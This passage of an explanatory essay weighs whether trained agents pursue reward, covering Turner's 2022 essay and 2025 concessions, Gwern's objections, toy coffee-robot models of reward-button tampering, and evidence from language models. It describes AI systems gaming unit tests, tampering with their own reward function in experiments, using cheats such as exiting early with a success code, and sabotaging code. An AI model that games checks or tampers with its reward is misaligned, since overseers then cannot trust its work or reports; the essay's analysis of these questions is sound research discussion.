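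The lower bounds offer little protection if Cohen's assumptions hold. The robot then only has to decide between two hypotheses, which it can do in one episode, without learning a table of a million states.

### Planning, search and learning to learn

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to *model-free* policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without building a model of the environment. Critics had pointed to planning agents such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games. It looks ahead through possible moves, rates the resulting positions with a neural network, and picks the most promising move.

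Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued in 2024 that AlphaZero optimises reward in every sense that matters. The more it searches, the closer its estimates come to the true result of the game, whatever errors the network makes. It sacrifices pieces when that makes winning more likely, even though capturing pieces had usually been a good sign. Turner replied that most of AlphaZero's skill comes from the network rather than the search, and that the system might be pursuing something that accompanied reward in training, such as winning.

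For board games this difference has no practical effect. AlphaZero's search covers only positions and moves, not the computer that records the result. Within that model, winning and getting the reward are the same thing, so AlphaZero can maximise its reward without evaluating any way to tamper with it.

Gwern also argues that model-free training can itself produce an agent that plans for reward. The example is a choice between two arms, where the left arm usually gives a reward. A network with no inputs, trained with REINFORCE, learns to choose left, and it keeps choosing left if the arms are swapped after training stops. A second network is trained the same way, but it has a memory, sees the rewards it has received, and has the arms swapped from time to time during training. Once its parameters are fixed, this network still responds to a swap by choosing the wrong arm a few times and then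 switching.

Bayes' rule determines how many failures the agent should accept. Suppose the good arm gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the prior odds that a swap has just happened are 1 in 1,000. Each failure is four times as likely after a swap as before. Five failures multiply the odds by 4⁵ = 1,024, which makes a swap about as likely as not.

So the outer training method doesn't determine whether the resulting agent responds to reward. An agent must respond to reward to perform well when the rewards keep changing. This network does track reward, but it only chooses between two arms and can't receive input from anywhere else, so there is nothing it could tamper with.

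Language models are harder to classify. Gwern considers them model-based even before any reinforcement learning, while Turner's 2022 essay had set pretrained models aside. Some systems also explicitly optimise a score after training. In *best-of-n* sampling, a model writes several answers, a second model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This selects for high scores whether or not the first model itself pursues them, so as the number of answers grows, the system becomes more likely to return one that scores well because of a flaw in the scoring model.

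### What Turner conceded in 2025

Turner returned to the subject in December 2025, because readers kept asking whether cheating by language models had proved him wrong. He distinguished two behaviours that are both called "reward hacking". In *reward optimisation*, an agent tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the function that computes it. In *specification gaming*, it finds an unintended solution that earns a high reward, such as writing a program that returns the expected test answers without solving the problem. His 2022 essay was about reward optimisation, and he thought nearly everything people had observed was specification gaming.

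Turner withdrew one of his earlier arguments, however. He had reasoned that reward could become an agent's main goal only if thoughts about reward appeared early in training, when the agent would know nothing about reward. But a language model has already read about reward, reinforcement learning and AI systems that cheat, so some of its thoughts before a successful answer may concern reward, and training can strengthen them. He added that a model might also learn the stereotype that clever AIs chase reward, and act on it because it sees itself as a clever AI.

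He still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not turn a system into a reward optimizer on its own. He said a system would count against this prediction if, more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, it chose a higher reward signal without completing the task over completing the task without the signal, and if it also tried to influence the signal itself. This behaviour would have to come from standard training, without any instruction to maximise reward.

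### When the bounds rule out optimal agents

People on both sides assume that real agents fall short of optimal behaviour. The bounds imply this only if three conditions hold. The states that matter must far outnumber those that the agent's experience covers. Experience in some of the states that matter must give the agent little information about the others. And the agent must not start with knowledge that fills the gap, as a pretrained model with good coverage does.

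Suppose an environment has 1.1 million unrelated states, each with one right action out of ten, and training has covered 100,000 of them. If the agent then meets all states equally often, it chooses correctly about 18% of the time, 9% because it has learned the answer and 9% by luck. No algorithm can do better without other information about the right actions.

Agents that people train often have such information. PPO's 95 optimal policies show that "trained agents are not optimal" is false as a general rule. The claim is more plausible for an agent that acts in the open world, where "optimal" means the best of everything the agent could do, including tampering in ways nobody has thought of.

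### Two robots with the same return

An agent that is certainly not optimal may still seek reward. For example, two coffee robots might both have access to the button in the laboratory. One always delivers coffee, while the other always goes for the button but gets it to work in only 16% of episodes.

| | Delivers coffee | Goes for the button |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 96% | 16% |
| Reward when it succeeds | 1 | 6 |
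| Average reward per episode | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Shortfall from the optimum of 6 | 5.04 | 5.04 |
| Deliveries in 100 episodes | 96 | 0 |

Both robots are equally far from optimal, but only the one that is worse at carrying out its chosen plan seeks reward. Any theorem that refers only to their returns, whether it concerns regret, sample complexity or ε-optimality, applies equally to both.

Optimal behaviour also does not show that an agent pursues reward. If the button is out of reach, a robot that delivers coffee every time is exactly optimal, yet it may have no interest in reward. Disconnecting the reward for deliveries could distinguish a robot that cares about coffee, which would keep delivering it, from one that pursues reward, which would keep trying to reach the button.

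### From optimal policies to trained ones

The argument that agents will tamper because optimal policies do needs a further premise, that training brings the agent close to the optimum. With that premise the argument is valid. An episode in which the robot leaves the button alone earns at most 1, and any other earns at most 6. If the robot is within ε of the optimum, the probability q that it presses the button during an episode must satisfy

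6q + (1 − q) ≥ 6 − ε, that is, q ≥ 1 − ε/5.

With ε = 1, the robot tampers in at least 80% of episodes.

The bounds undermine the premise. Suppose the button works only after the robot enters a 40-digit binary code, and wrong codes give no clue. Any learner needs about 550 billion attempts for an even chance of finding the right one. No training procedure can guarantee near-optimal behaviour in every environment of that kind with far fewer attempts, so the optimal policy's tampering is no reason to expect the trained policy to tamper.

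This leaves cases where an agent can easily discover tampering by chance. If pressing the button is a fifth action that works anywhere, a robot acting at random presses it 1.2 times per episode on average and delivers coffee about once in 3,900 episodes. Nearly any learning algorithm will find the button first. Tampering is then predictable without a theorem about optimal policies, because the agent's early experience leads to it.

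### Actions the agent has never tried

Turner's essay suggests a different reason for confidence. In the REINFORCE formula, only actions the agent takes contribute to the change in its parameters. If the robot has never pressed the button, no reward has strengthened pressing it.

That holds for a table with a separate entry for each action, but a network's parameters affect many actions at once. Suppose the robot chooses between two actions by comparing two predictions, how much score each will bring and how much each will help with the task. It presses the button with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where

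x = w · (extra score from pressing) + v · (extra task success from pressing).

Suppose pretraining leaves w at 0 and v at 2. During training, score and task success always rise together, so every update changes w and v by the same amount. Training ends with w at 3 and v at 5, and the robot has still never pressed the button.

Now put it next to the button. Pressing would bring 5 more points than delivering coffee and one delivery fewer.

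| What the robot can predict | x | Chance of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| It has no concept of score, only of the task | −5 | 0.7% |
| It has the concept but thinks the button does nothing | −8 | 0.03% |
| It knows the button gives 6 points | 10 | 99.995% |

The first row is the kind of agent Turner had in mind in 2022. It has no concept of score, so it has no w for training to increase. The last two rows describe the same trained robot and differ only in a fact about the button, which the robot could learn from a manual or a line of code, or simply guess. The fact that an agent has never tampered is therefore little reassurance if it can work out what tampering would do and training has made predicted score affect its choices.

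Using only two weights greatly simplifies a real network, which may rely on the task much more than on the score. Training on cases where the task and the score conflict would lower w further. The bounds do not constrain w, which depends on the predictions the agent was already using before training and on what correlated with reward during training.

### Evidence from language models

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, became known for gaming unit tests, the small checks programmers use to see whether code works. Olli Järviniemi, reviewing *Reward is not the optimization target*, called this a real-life example of reward-seeking. Turner classifies it as specification gaming. The model's behaviour alone can't settle the disagreement, because an agent that wants the reward and an agent that wants the tests to pass would write the same code.

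A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. Turner lists several readings of a sentence like "To get higher reward, I should do X". The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating a phrase from texts about AI. It may want the reward as a means to something else, or value the reward itself.

In 2024 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested tampering more directly. They trained a model to exploit a series of increasingly serious flaws in its tasks, then gave it the chance to change its own reward function, something its training had not covered. According to Turner, it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, which he takes as support for his view. The result does show that a model with a history of cheating seldom went on to tamper, but the eight cases also count against the idea that an agent takes only actions that have already earned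 it reward. The model is now more than two years old, and the test covers only tampering, whereas a model could choose its actions for the sake of reward without ever changing its reward function.

Anthropic's 2025 work on reward hacking used coding environments from Claude's actual training. The researchers first gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, such as ending a program with a success code before any test could fail. The model learned to use these tricks, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in unrelated settings, for example by sabotaging code. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour did not appear.

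The model earned its rewards with the same tricks however the instructions presented them, but what else it learned depended on that presentation. A model's return in training is therefore a poor guide to its motives, even if we know exactly how it earned that return. The experiment does not show that the model wanted reward for its own sake. A general willingness to break rules would explain the sabotage at least as well, since the sabotage earned no reward.

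METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has also reported that models cheat in some of its tests. Such cheating shows that a model will take a score it has not earned, but not what it would do if it had to choose between an honest solution and a high score.

If agents went out of their way to learn how they were being scored, that would be more suggestive that they pursue reward. An example would be agents in a security test that broke into the scoring program to see how it worked but left the answers alone.

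That would be close to what Cohen's argument predicts, an agent that goes to considerable trouble to find out where its score comes from. However, an evaluation's scorer is not necessarily the source of an agent's reward in training. An agent that only wanted to complete its assignment might also want to know what the scorer would accept as complete. To separate these motives, researchers would have to give agents a choice between a finished task that the scorer marks as failed and an unfinished one that it marks as passed.
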